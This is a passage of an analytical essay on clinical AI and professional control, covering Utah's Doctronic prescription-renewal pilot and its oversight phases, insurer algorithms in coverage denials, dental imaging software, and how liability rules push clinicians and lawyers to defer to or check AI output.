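Doctronic, a health technology company, offers the renewals through a chatbot. A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software checks the prescription against a national database of pharmacy records and asks about side effects, other medicines and recent changes in health. It then recommends the renewal or passes the case to a doctor. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports a price of $4 per renewal.

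State law reserves prescribing for licensed professionals, so the company needed an exemption. In 2024, Utah's legislature created an AI office that can temporarily set rules aside if the agency that enforces them agrees. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "draft", grants the exemption. For 12 months, the state's licensing division would take no action over unlicensed practice when the software renewed prescriptions within the agreed terms.

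The division made a similar promise to Doctronic's doctors. It will not enforce its rules on unprofessional conduct over a renewal if the doctor only serves as the named prescriber, relying on the software and never dealing with the patient. A doctor's name can therefore appear on a prescription that the doctor never considered. Patients keep their right to sue. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says licensing standards for the responsible professionals are "untouched", which is hard to reconcile with the division's promise.

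The software may renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed it. It may not start a treatment or change a dose. The agreed list has about 190 drugs, including blood pressure pills, antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners, as well as two products familiar to dentists, chlorhexidine for gum disease and sodium fluoride. It excludes controlled substances and injections.

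The state delegated here, because we know who made the decision, when and within what limits, and the office can undo it by cancelling the agreement at any time. But the decision also took control away from doctors, since neither the profession nor the patient's own doctor agreed to it. According to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program*, Zach Boyd, who directs the AI office, told the state's medical board that individual physicians could not opt out because the choice belonged to the patient.

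### From full review to spot checks

The agreement reduces doctors' involvement in three phases.

| Phase | Renewals a doctor reviews | When | Original length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All | Before the pharmacy receives them | First 250 patients |
| 2 | All | Afterwards | Next 1,000 patients |
| 3 | 5–10% | Monthly | Ongoing |

The state later tightened the first step. Each group of medicines must now reach 250 prescriptions separately before moving to phase 2, and the office must approve the move. Under the original rule, easy renewals for allergy tablets could have helped qualify the software to renew blood thinners.

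Even 250 prescriptions per group is a small sample for detecting rare errors. If the software made a dangerous mistake once in every 1,000 renewals, there would be a 78% chance (0.999 to the power of 250) that the first 250 contained none. Phase 1 can reveal frequent errors, but rarer ones would mostly appear after doctors had stopped checking renewals in advance.

Accounts of phase 2 also differ. The agreement calls for a doctor to review every renewal in that phase, but Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check a 10% sample. If the state allowed this, nine in ten renewals would lose human review one phase earlier than agreed.

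### The medical board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the AI office asking it to suspend the programme immediately. The board complained that it had learned of the programme only after it launched. It argued that each refill requires a new clinical decision, since a patient may have developed side effects, started an interacting drug or stayed for years on a treatment that no longer suits them.

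Associated Press' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) dates this letter to March, but the letter is dated 20 April 2026. The confusion probably comes from the board's March meeting, where members put their complaints to Boyd in person. The board dated the agreement to 6 January, the day Politico reported on the programme, but the parties had signed it more than two months earlier, so there had been time to consult the board.

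The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a doctor was still approving every renewal. They noted that 11 of the 14 board members had signed, and reminded the board that its role is advisory. The department also told KUER that state law had not required it to consult the board.

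The state was probably within its powers, but the board's complaint had merit. On 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) addressed concerns that medical and pharmacy board members had raised publicly about particular drugs. The office proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and asking patients on blood thinners about signs of bleeding before each refill. It also stated that the list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, yet it recommended a blood test for patients on chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug on the list. The experts who vetted the list before launch had either overlooked these risks or accepted them. Flecainide and butalbital, a headache drug, have since come off the list.

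The state has involved the board more since then. The two now have a joint working group on AI. In undated slides in *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah asks the board to help evaluate about 40 new proposals. Another company, Nolla Health, met the board before winning approval for its software to write first prescriptions for acne creams. A physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). The doctors could not stop the earlier programme, but their objections gained them influence over later ones, which also give software more to do.

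### The company's case

Doctronic's argument starts with patients who go without their medicine. Its proposal to the state notes that all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least some areas. The state's memo includes an estimate that 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. Someone without a provider who runs out of blood pressure pills may wait weeks for an appointment, and going without the pills may be riskier than renewing them after an imperfect check.

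The company's founders also cite an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because people don't take medicines as prescribed. Co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to friction in getting the prescription, but he includes unaffordable drugs in that friction, and a renewal service doesn't make drugs cheaper. Doctronic could therefore prevent only a smaller share, which nobody has measured. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledged on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that it had no robust evidence of benefit yet.

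A better argument is that ordinary renewals often involve little checking. According to the state's memo, a covering clinician may approve refill requests from a queue without looking closely at recent tests, and a Utah pharmacist can already supply an emergency refill for up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's authorisation. Doctronic's software at least asks every patient about side effects and interactions. The memo qualifies this comparison, since a pharmacist may know the customer and an emergency doctor can examine the patient, whereas the chatbot has only the pharmacy record and the patient's answers. Missing test results also matter most in long-term illness.

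The company's claims about safety go well beyond its evidence. Co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Politico that the AI is "infinitely safer than a human doctor." In the company's main study, its software's treatment plans matched those of clinicians in 99.2% of 500 urgent care consultations. Company scientists wrote the study, which tested diagnosis and treatment of new complaints rather than renewals.

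Data from the programme itself are more relevant. In the first five months, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations and wanted more information before deciding on the rest. Of the cases that the software passed to a doctor, reviewers thought 31% didn't need it. For every 1,000 requests, that works out as follows:

- The software recommends about 720 renewals. The first doctor accepts about 655 and holds back about 65.
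- It passes about 280 requests to a doctor, who considers about 87 of them overly cautious.

Fierce Healthcare also reports a higher figure of 97%, which counts recommended renewals that either the first or a second physician found appropriate. But as the article describes the process, a second physician reviewed only the cases where the first had not agreed, so the second review could raise the figure but not lower it. Even by this count, about 22 of the 720 renewals had neither physician's approval, and they would have gone to the pharmacy if the software had been working alone.

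The 22 patients would not necessarily have come to harm. About three months after launch, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, and Doctronic, using a published risk scale, rated the disagreements as minor-to-moderate risk at most. According to the state's slides, reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with one another. However, the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the state has since arranged for an independent evaluation.

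The overcautious cases may matter more later, because Oskowitz said the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals in response to them. This involves the same trade-off as setting the threshold in a dental imaging tool, since a looser setting will send fewer patients to a doctor unnecessarily but probably also miss more who need one. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* cites Stanford professor Michelle Mello's warning about such "scope creep", in which a vendor significantly changes an accepted tool with less scrutiny than it faced at first. Utah's office says it is in no hurry to make the system less cautious.

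### Where the programme stood in late 2026

Doctronic had not moved to automatic renewals by the autumn. In October, Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report, reported that doctors still approved every recommendation. The agreement's first year ended that month, and the state had said that continuing it would require a new decision. HealthDay wrote on 4 November that the state had kept the programme after the board's protest, but did not mention an extension.

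Utah has expanded its AI pilots to other companies. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) lists three agreements announced on 5 October, covering acne prescriptions by Nolla, prescription refills by August AI, and exercise plans for pelvic floor problems. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that August AI's programme will have outside evaluators, better links to patients' records and a formula for judging which drugs are too risky. These measures address much the same weaknesses that critics had found in Doctronic's programme.

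In a narrower dental case, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy gave Dentacor, which runs mobile hygiene clinics in shelters and recovery programmes, a 12-month exemption to test an AI-assisted tool for reading X-rays. Supervision rules can limit how many patients such clinics see, so dentists may face the same question as Utah's doctors about how much of their supervision protects patients who might otherwise get no care.

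### Insurers and the clinician's licence

An insurer can influence treatment by refusing to pay for it, which requires no waiver and leaves the clinician's licence untouched. It can use software in that decision before treatment, when considering whether to authorise it, or afterwards, when reviewing the claim. Refusals also affect later cases. A dentist who has had several crowns rejected may stop proposing crowns for similar teeth, to spare the patient a bill and the staff an appeal. The insurer at first takes away individual decisions, but over time the dentist may passively cede control by following the insurer's standard without checking whether it suits the patient.

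The best-known dispute concerns UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer. In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, a lawsuit filed in Minnesota in November 2023, families of patients allege that the company used an algorithm called nH Predict in place of doctors' judgement. The tool estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. The families allege that UnitedHealth stopped paying when the predicted time ran out, even if the patient's doctors thought the patient needed more care. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions and says it is a guide to the care a patient may need.

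The complaint's most quoted claim is that the tool has a 90% error rate. That figure is the alleged share of appealed denials that were reversed, and the complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. If both figures are right, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the reversal rate isn't a reliable estimate of how many of the 9,980 unappealed denials were wrongful, though many might have been.

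In February 2025, a federal judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The judge let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith, partly because patients had been told in their plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. The judge did not decide whether an algorithm had denied anyone care, and the case moved into discovery, where the parties exchange evidence.

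A tool could control such decisions even while people still formally make them. In 2023, the health news outlet STAT reported that managers at the UnitedHealth subsidiary that used nH Predict told employees to keep patients' stays within 1% of the length the algorithm projected. STAT relied on documents and former staff, and the court did not test its account in the ruling described here. If the report is accurate, an employee who often disagreed with the algorithm would have missed the target, however good their reasons.

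### One vendor on both sides of a dental claim

Dentists often attach an X-ray to a claim, which gives dental insurers an advantage over most medical insurers. Claims software such as Anthem's can use the X-ray to speed up payment for obvious cases and to detect when a dentist bills for filling healthy teeth, which a manager's dashboard might not show.

It can also misjudge sound treatment. Suppose dentists claim for 100 fillings, 90 on decayed surfaces and 10 on healthy ones, and an insurer questions every claim where its software sees no decay. With the sensitivity and specificity that Overjet reported to the FDA, the software would fail to mark about 21 of the decayed surfaces and almost all of the 10 healthy ones. The insurer would then question about 31 claims, two-thirds of them for justified fillings. In practice that share should be lower, because decay deep enough to fill is easier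 to see on an X-ray than the early lesions that such tests include. But some problems are hard to see wherever the software's threshold is set. A cracked tooth can look normal on an X-ray, and the dentist may know about it only from an examination and the patient's pain.

Overjet sells its software to both dental practices and insurers. This is convenient for dentists, who can see roughly what the insurer's software will mark and add a photograph or a note before submitting a claim. But it could also give one company unusual influence over what counts as decay. A dentist who leaves a marked tooth alone may already have to explain this to the practice's owner. If the insurer uses the same standard, a dentist who fills an unmarked tooth has to explain that to the insurer, so agreeing with the software becomes easiest whether or not it marks a tooth.

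The two checks would also no longer be independent. If the practice's software wrongly marks a shadow as decay and the dentist accepts it, similar software at the insurer is likely to make the same mistake and approve the filling. The insurer could avoid this by using a different product or sending a sample of claims to dentists who haven't seen any marks. The vendor could help by telling customers whether its two products share a model and a threshold.

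### What a signature changes

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, lets health plans use AI in reviewing care but doesn't allow the software to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may decide whether care is medically necessary. The software must also use the patient's own history and circumstances, not only group data. The law covers specialised health plans, including dental plans.

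It makes sense for the law to focus on refusals, because patients are rarely harmed when an insurer approves treatment too quickly. In Utah, the dangerous error is approving a drug the patient should no longer take. A human check is therefore most useful on whichever decision, refusal or approval, harms patients when it is wrong.

SB 1120 has limits even for refusals. An insurer can still reject a claim on contractual grounds rather than medical necessity, for example because the plan covers only one crown per tooth every five years. The law would also do little for patients like those in the UnitedHealth case, because federal law displaces most state regulation of their plans. SB 1120 also requires a qualified person to make the decision but sets no minimum time for doing so.

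The time doctors spend on each review matters. ProPublica reported in 2023 that software at Cigna, another large US insurer, flagged claims for tests and procedures that didn't match the company's list of accepted diagnoses, and that Cigna doctors then signed the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022, they refused more than 300,000 requests for payment, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Five minutes per claim would have taken 25,000 hours. Cigna replied that the process was meant to speed up payment and applied to routine, low-cost services that patients had already received.

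A doctor can't open a patient's record in 1.2 seconds, let alone judge whether a test was necessary. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the doctors kept formal authority over each denial, but whoever had written the list held real authority. A law that requires only a physician's decision might change who signs the denial letter but leave the rest of such a process the same.

In Doctronic's first phase, by contrast, reviewers held back 9% of the renewals that the software recommended, so their approval was evidently not always a formality. The two cases differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of review time, and neither company randomly gave some reviewers longer than others. But it seems safe to conclude that a required signature changes outcomes only if the reviewer can look at the case and isn't penalised for disagreeing.

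In June 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organisation, adopted policies that address part of this problem. Fierce Healthcare's *From Medicaid work requirement exemptions to AI safeguards in coverage* reports that the AMA now opposes using autonomous or semi-autonomous AI as a substitute for a physician's review of coverage. It wants coverage decisions to rest on current evidence, and will press for regular audits of AI tools that review clinical care. Audits could expose a process like Cigna's, which a rule that only requires physician review might not. The policies don't bind insurers, so their effect depends on whether lawmakers and regulators adopt them.

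The AMA also voted against ownership structures and contracts that give unlicensed companies "direct or de facto control" over medical practices. The phrase covers companies that control a practice without holding a medical licence, much as a dental service organisation might through its choice of software.

### Protecting patients and protecting income

Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute told the Associated Press that economic interests and worries about jobs lie behind much of this opposition to medical AI. His think tank has written template legislation that would let states license AI medical services. At the June meeting where it adopted its AI policies, the AMA also objected to calling physicians "providers". It has often used similar language to oppose letting other professions do more of what doctors do.

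Dentistry offers one of the clearest examples of a profession protecting its income. In the 2000s, non-dentists in North Carolina began offering cheap teeth whitening. Dentists complained to the state's dental board, whose members were mostly practising dentists, and the board sent the non-dentists letters ordering them to stop. Most of the complaints were about the low prices, and few mentioned harm to customers. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a board controlled by people active in the market it regulates has no immunity from competition law unless the state actively supervises it.

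Money is a less convincing explanation of the dispute in Utah. In its own proposal, Doctronic says that refills take up doctors' time and contribute to burnout, and that clinicians often renew prescriptions without seeing the patient. If so, most doctors have little income to lose from refills themselves. They may still worry about losing the appointments that some patients need to get a renewal, or about what software will be allowed to do next. The companies have financial interests too. Doctronic charges for renewals and sells $39 video visits, and an insurer saves money on each claim it refuses.

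Nearly everyone in these disputes has something to gain, so motives are a poor guide to who is right. A more useful test is whether someone with no stake in the outcome could check the objection. Clinical experts could check the concern about flecainide by examining the drug's risks, and the state then removed the drug. The board's broader claim, that every refill requires a fresh clinical assessment, is harder to defend when doctors themselves approve refills from a queue. To argue this convincingly, the profession would need to show that its own reviews catch problems the software misses.

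## Does making professionals responsible keep them in control?

Professional bodies mostly try to keep such reviews careful by holding whoever signs a decision responsible for it, whatever the software advised. This responsibility gives a dentist a reason to check the software's marks, but not the time to do so or any say over the settings. It may also make disagreeing with the software feel riskier than going along with it.

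### The rule that the dentist answers

The Royal College of Dental Surgeons of Ontario (RCDSO), the province's dental regulator, wrote in a consultation draft of *Artificial Intelligence in Dentistry* that dentists "remain responsible and accountable for their clinical care, decision-making, and documentation." Its council approved the final guidance in September 2025 (RCDSO, 2025). The BDA warns British dentists that accountability "rests with you as the dental professional" if AI gives them inaccurate advice.

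Organisations that defend dentists against claims take the same position. In *Top 10 frequently asked questions on AI in dentistry*, Rattan (2026) advises members of Dental Protection that they cannot transfer their duty of care to an algorithm, even one whose workings they can't see. Members can ask for help over their use of AI only if a human oversees it and makes the final decision. A dentist who let a fully autonomous system decide might therefore face a claim without that help.

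There is a good case for holding professionals responsible. Patients need an identifiable person to complain to, and software has no licence that a regulator could revoke. If dentists could blame the program for every error, they would have less reason to check it. But the threat of blame improves care only if mistakes come to light and the person blamed could have prevented them.

### Following wrong advice and rejecting right advice

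To win a negligence claim, a patient generally has to show that the dentist owed them a duty of care, fell below the required standard and injured them as a result. English courts judge that standard mainly by two cases. Under *Bolam* (1957), a clinician is not negligent if a responsible body of fellow professionals would have accepted what they did. *Bolitho* (1997) added that this professional opinion must stand up to logical scrutiny.

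AI has not changed these tests so far. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, published a statement on AI harms in July 2026. *Bolam* still applies, according to a law firm's commentary on it, Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026). NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims for the health service in England, notes that no court has yet clarified the standard of care for clinicians using AI. It expects disputes over whether the clinician relied on the tool appropriately, followed the training and guidance for it, and took account of its known limitations.

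Suppose a dentist fills a sound tooth because the software marked it as decayed. The software's error doesn't settle the patient's claim either way. The dentist has a defence if careful dentists would also have read the shadow on the X-ray as decay. The defence is much weaker if the dentist drilled without examining the tooth or ignored the manufacturer's warning about overlapping teeth.

Suppose instead that the software correctly marks decay, but the dentist dismisses the mark and the patient returns a year later with an abscess. The question is again whether a responsible dentist could have dismissed the mark, perhaps because the tooth looked and felt sound. Sánchez observes that a clinician may be liable for misdiagnosis after following wrong advice, or for disregarding available information after rejecting correct advice.

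Dentists may feel more at risk when they dismiss an AI's mark on an X-ray than when they act on it. Lawton, Porter and Habli (2025), in *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'*, argue that a clinician who rejects a recommendation will have to justify it if the patient comes to harm, because this is an obvious line of questioning in court. In dentistry, a wrongly dismissed mark may also be easier to prove than an unnecessary filling. The mark stays on file, and a lawyer can compare it with a later X-ray that shows the decay. But drilling for a filling destroys the healthy surface that would have shown the tooth didn't need one, and a patient whose tooth doesn't hurt has little reason to complain.

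A simple calculation shows how this could lead a dentist to defer to the software. Let p be the chance that a mark is right, A the expected cost to the dentist of acting on a false mark, and R the expected cost of rejecting a true one. A dentist who considered only their own legal risk would go along with the mark whenever

p × R > (1 − p) × A, or equivalently p > A / (A + R)

If rejecting a true mark costs the dentist as much as acting on a false one, the dentist acts on marks that are more likely right than wrong. If rejecting a true mark costs four times as much, the dentist acts on any mark with more than a 20% chance of being right. In the earlier example based on the ADEPT study, 37% of the enamel findings made with AI were correct, so this dentist would treat them all, although most of the surfaces were healthy. The fourfold ratio is invented, and most dentists care about more than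 lawsuits. But personal liability can push a dentist to follow the software as well as to check it.

Liability could also encourage defensive care, such as an extra X-ray or a referral to settle a doubtful mark. Sánchez considers this plausible but notes that nobody has tested it.

### How jurors judge the doctor

In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) tested how other people judge these decisions. They gave 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians a story about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor consulted the hospital's AI system about her chemotherapy dose. They varied whether the system recommended a standard or a non-standard dose and whether the doctor followed the recommendation. The woman was harmed in every version.

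Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful practitioners could have made the same decision. The Americans stood in for jurors, and the physicians for the medical experts whom German courts appoint and whose opinions often decide such cases.

| AI recommended | Doctor gave | US adults | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Standard dose | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
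| Standard dose | Non-standard dose | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Non-standard dose | Non-standard dose | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard dose | Standard dose | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

(The journal prints the 6.07 as 60.07, which must be a slip on a seven-point scale.)

The most useful comparisons are between doctors who gave the same treatment. When the doctor gave the standard dose, Americans rated the doctor 5.45 if the AI had recommended it and 5.03 if the AI had recommended something else. German adults also rated the doctor lower for overruling the AI, while the difference among German physicians was smaller and could be chance. When the doctor gave the non-standard dose, Americans and German physicians were more forgiving if the AI had recommended it, but German adults rated the doctor almost the same either way. So a doctor's decision often looked more reasonable when it matched the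 AI's recommendation, even though the patient got the same drug at the same dose and suffered the same harm.

Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law need not stop doctors from using AI, but their results also suggest that the law may discourage doctors from overruling it. The effects were modest, with differences under one point and every average above the midpoint of the scale. Participants read a short story online, without hearing lawyers or expert witnesses, and rated the decision rather than reaching a verdict.

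How the doctor used the AI also affects the verdict. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes an experiment, published in March 2026, in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI had correctly flagged. Mock jurors were almost 50% more likely to side with the patient if the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, than if they had read it twice. One of the two readings was without the AI, according to AJMC (2026). An earlier version of the paper, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, reports 282 participants.

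Jurors gave credit for an independent reading even though it didn't help the patient. The threat of a lawsuit might therefore help dentists keep control by encouraging them to look at the X-ray before the AI's marks. It might equally encourage a token first look for the record, and an employed dentist may not have time for either.

AJMC also reports that jurors were less likely to side with the patient when they knew the AI's error rates. Dismissing a mark probably looks less careless if the jury knows that a third of the product's marks are false alarms, as in the test of Diagnocat. But the dentist has to know that figure, and the vendor or the practice may not have supplied it.

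### The first claims and complaints

Real cases are only beginning to appear. Sánchez cites a September 2026 opinion article in which Daniel Sokol, a barrister who writes on medical ethics, reported that NHS Resolution had received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor in a patient's care. Sánchez's second-hand account doesn't give the number of claims or any outcomes. In guidance updated that month, NHS Resolution asks organisations to report potential AI claims early because such claims are still relatively new.

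Figures for complaints to regulators are firmer. HSJ (2026), a British trade journal on health management, found that the General Medical Council, which regulates doctors, received eight complaints alleging inappropriate use of AI in 2025, each about a different doctor. It closed six at the first stage and investigated two, one of which it had closed by July 2026. It received another six, about five doctors, in the first half of 2026. The nursing regulator received four referrals in 2025 and one in the first part of 2026.

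These are allegations, and most of the 2025 complaints to the General Medical Council didn't reach an investigation. There may be few complaints because AI seldom causes harm, because patients seldom know it was used, or because they haven't had time to complain. A patient whose dentist overlooked a lesion that the software hadn't marked would probably blame the dentist and never mention the software. Few clinicians have yet seen a colleague punished for relying on AI, so any deterrent effect comes mostly from the possibility of punishment.

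Lawton, Porter and Habli's paper reports on simulated consultations in which British diabetes and obstetrics clinicians used a mock AI tool to advise actors. In interviews afterwards, the clinicians widely agreed that they would be liable if something went wrong. One said they would not risk their General Medical Council registration on the strength of the tool's statistics. The researchers concluded that clinicians who feel responsible for a tool they can't assess may switch it off. Fear of blame could therefore lead some clinicians to defer to AI and others to ignore good advice.

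### Blame and the nearest human

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) described a related problem in *Moral Crumple Zones*. She argued that the nearest human in a highly automated system can take the blame even if they had little control over what happened, which protects the system and its makers. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

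One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators made serious mistakes, but an indicator light on the control panel had led them to believe a valve was closed when it was stuck open. Much of the blame still fell on the operators, who had not designed the panel.

In *AI Is Already Writing in NHS Records. Who Pays When It's Wrong?*, the British blogger rationals retells a case that fits this pattern. An AI tool summarising a London man's hospital letter recorded heart disease and type 2 diabetes, when he had been treated for tonsillitis. It also made up a hospital on "Care Road" in "Health City". The man then received an invitation to diabetic eye screening. An NHS representative called it "a one-off case of human error", because a member of staff had noticed problems in the draft but got distracted and saved the wrong version.

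That person did make a mistake, but calling the episode human error leaves out the software that generated the false diagnoses and whoever decided that relying on one busy person to correct them was enough protection. The account is second-hand, so it is better as an illustration than as evidence of how the NHS usually explains such failures.

*Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) explains why English law tends to steer claims towards the clinician. A patient who sues the software company under product liability law has to identify and prove a defect in an opaque program, which is expensive. Software supplied without hardware may not even count as a product under the Consumer Protection Act 1987. It is much easier to show that the doctor made a mistake. The employer then usually pays, because vicarious liability makes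 employers answer for their employees' negligence, but this still requires a finding that the employee was at fault.

The clinician can try to recover some of the money from the developer, but faces the same problems of proof, and the contract may rule it out. NHS Resolution expects far more claims against NHS organisations than against developers. For NHS hospital doctors, the burden is therefore often less financial than professional and personal. It can mean an investigation, a damaged reputation, or the depression and anxiety that sometimes follow a serious error.

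### A busy dentist with the employer's software

Elish's argument applies only partly to dentistry. Suppose a dentist works for a group that chose the imaging software, set it to show its marks immediately and booked check-ups every 15 minutes. The program doesn't mark early decay between two molars. The dentist glances at the marked teeth, finds nothing else and moves on. Eighteen months later, the patient needs a root canal.

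This dentist had some control, because the whole X-ray was on the screen and nothing prevented the dentist from noticing the shadow or adding a mark. By contrast, the drivers in Lawton and colleagues' comparison got control back from Tesla Autopilot less than a second before a collision. It seems fair for the dentist to carry some of the blame, especially since the patient relied on a licensed person having looked.

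But the employer, not the dentist, could change the display, lengthen the appointment or stop using the product. The employer was also better placed to discover the weakness, because one dentist sees a few missed lesions years apart, while a group with hundreds of dentists could find a pattern in its records. If the dentist alone takes the blame, the group has little reason to look for that pattern.

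The rule that "the dentist remains responsible" works better for a dentist who owns the practice. An owner who chose the software, ignored its documented limits and booked appointments too close together has most of the control that the rule assumes. It is reasonable to hold dentists responsible whether or not they own the practice, but the rule is much better suited to preventing the next error when they do.

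### Sharing the liability

One response is to hold more of the people who had control responsible. English law already does this to some extent. In 2022 the Court of Appeal held that a practice owner could owe a non-delegable duty to an NHS patient treated by self-employed dentists, meaning that the owner could not pass the duty on to them. Clyde & Co lists a similar duty for NHS trusts that use AI among the main points of the taskforce's statement. Mondaq's *Doctors bots and the buck* suggests that whoever buys a tool for a hospital must also owe patients and doctors some duty to assess and monitor it.

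Campaigners want developers to share the liability too. Medical Protection's *"Widening gulf" between AI and the law* (2026) calls for legislation that clearly classes AI systems as products. Lawton, Porter and Habli, whose research was funded by Medical Protection's foundation, recommend that AI tools give clinicians information but no treatment recommendations until the law changes. Medical Protection supports doctors facing claims, so it stands to gain if developers bear more of the cost. The argument still makes sense, because developers choose the threshold and the training data, and individual dentists can't correct either.

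Britain has moved slowly on this. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare acknowledged in September 2026 that clinicians could become liability sinks, but Medical Protection complained that the commission made no specific recommendation on product liability. The government accepted all 44 of the commission's recommendations in October, according to Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026). That leaves product liability largely to a separate Law Commission review. The EU has already reformed its product liability rules, but the changes don't apply in the UK after Brexit.

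Shared liability appears to match what many people think is fair. Mihut, Pantea and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Clinical AI in Dentistry*, surveyed 287 dental, legal and health professionals and patient representatives in Romania. When asked who is responsible for malpractice involving AI, 77.4% chose the treating clinician, 49.5% the developer and 28.3% the healthcare institution (they could choose more than one). The sample wasn't random, so these figures don't represent Romanian opinion. Strikingly, the institution came last, even though it often chooses the tool and sets the pace of work.

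Shared liability has its own risks. If patients could sue a developer for decay its software missed but rarely sued over false alarms, the developer could protect itself by lowering the threshold for marking decay. Dentists would then see more marks, a larger share of them wrong, and have to justify each one they rejected. Sharing liability can also let everyone assume that someone else is checking. Lawton, Porter and Habli propose adding other parties whose decisions contributed to the harm, without releasing clinicians from liability.

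### Recording the reasons

The other common response, recommended by both Rattan and NHS Resolution, is to have clinicians write down why they accepted or rejected the software's advice. Sokol adds, in Sánchez's summary, that the reason should be something other than that the system advised it. A note such as "surface intact on examination, shadow unchanged since 2024, review in six months" would help a dentist defend dismissing a mark made by the software.

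Requiring dentists to give reasons can support or weaken their judgement, depending on when the software asks for one. If it asks only when a dentist rejects a mark, disagreeing takes half a minute, compared with one click to agree. A careful dentist who rejected 40 false marks in a day would spend 20 minutes explaining correct decisions, while a colleague who accepted everything would spend no time on explanations. A practice could reduce this bias towards agreeing by asking for a short reason in both cases, or by reviewing a sample of accepted marks as well as rejected ones.

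Notes can also become a formality, particularly if the software offers a ready-made phrase. When the software misses a problem, there is no mark for the dentist to give a reason for rejecting, so notes do little about omission errors unless the dentist also records an independent reading.

The employer needs to keep records too. NHS Resolution says organisations should be able to show which version of a tool they were using at a given time and how they monitored its performance. Without these records, a dentist accused of missing an obvious lesion two years ago might be unable to prove what the software displayed or how it was set up.

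### Lawyers and invented citations

Lawyers are a useful test of the rule because they have long been personally responsible for what they file. In US federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies under Rule 11 that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the law. Checking whether a cited case exists usually takes minutes and gives a clear yes or no. If personal responsibility were enough to make professionals check AI output, invented citations should be rare.

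In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. The case made headlines worldwide. In July 2024, the American Bar Association advised in Formal Opinion 512 that lawyers remain responsible for their work when they use generative AI, and that how much they check should depend on the tool and the task.

The problem grew anyway. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions involving material that AI invented. It had passed 500 cases by November 2025, and he was finding two or three new ones a day that autumn. At that pace, the total would pass 1,000 by mid-2026.

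Courts often impose fines of a few thousand dollars, but some have gone further. A California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 in September 2025 for a brief in which 21 of 23 case quotations were fabricated. In July 2025, a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case and referred them to the state bar, reasoning that fines and public embarrassment had evidently failed to deter others. The English High Court considered two cases together in June 2025. In one, 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist, and the solicitor had relied on his client's legal research. The court referred the lawyers in both cases to their regulators and concluded that guidance alone was not enough.

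The count shows that personal responsibility, even with public sanctions, does not reliably make professionals check, but it can't show that responsibility has no effect. Nobody knows how many filings used AI, and courts handle millions of documents a year, so the failure rate could be low. It could also be falling even as cases rise, because far more lawyers now use these tools. Many of the filings in the database came from people representing themselves, who have no licence to lose.

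Most of these lawyers weren't in a moral crumple zone either, because they could usually choose whether to use the chatbot, look up each case and delete the ones that didn't exist. They had nearly all the control that the employed dentist lacks, but didn't use it. Making developers share the liability would do little for a lawyer who never looks up cases in a legal database.

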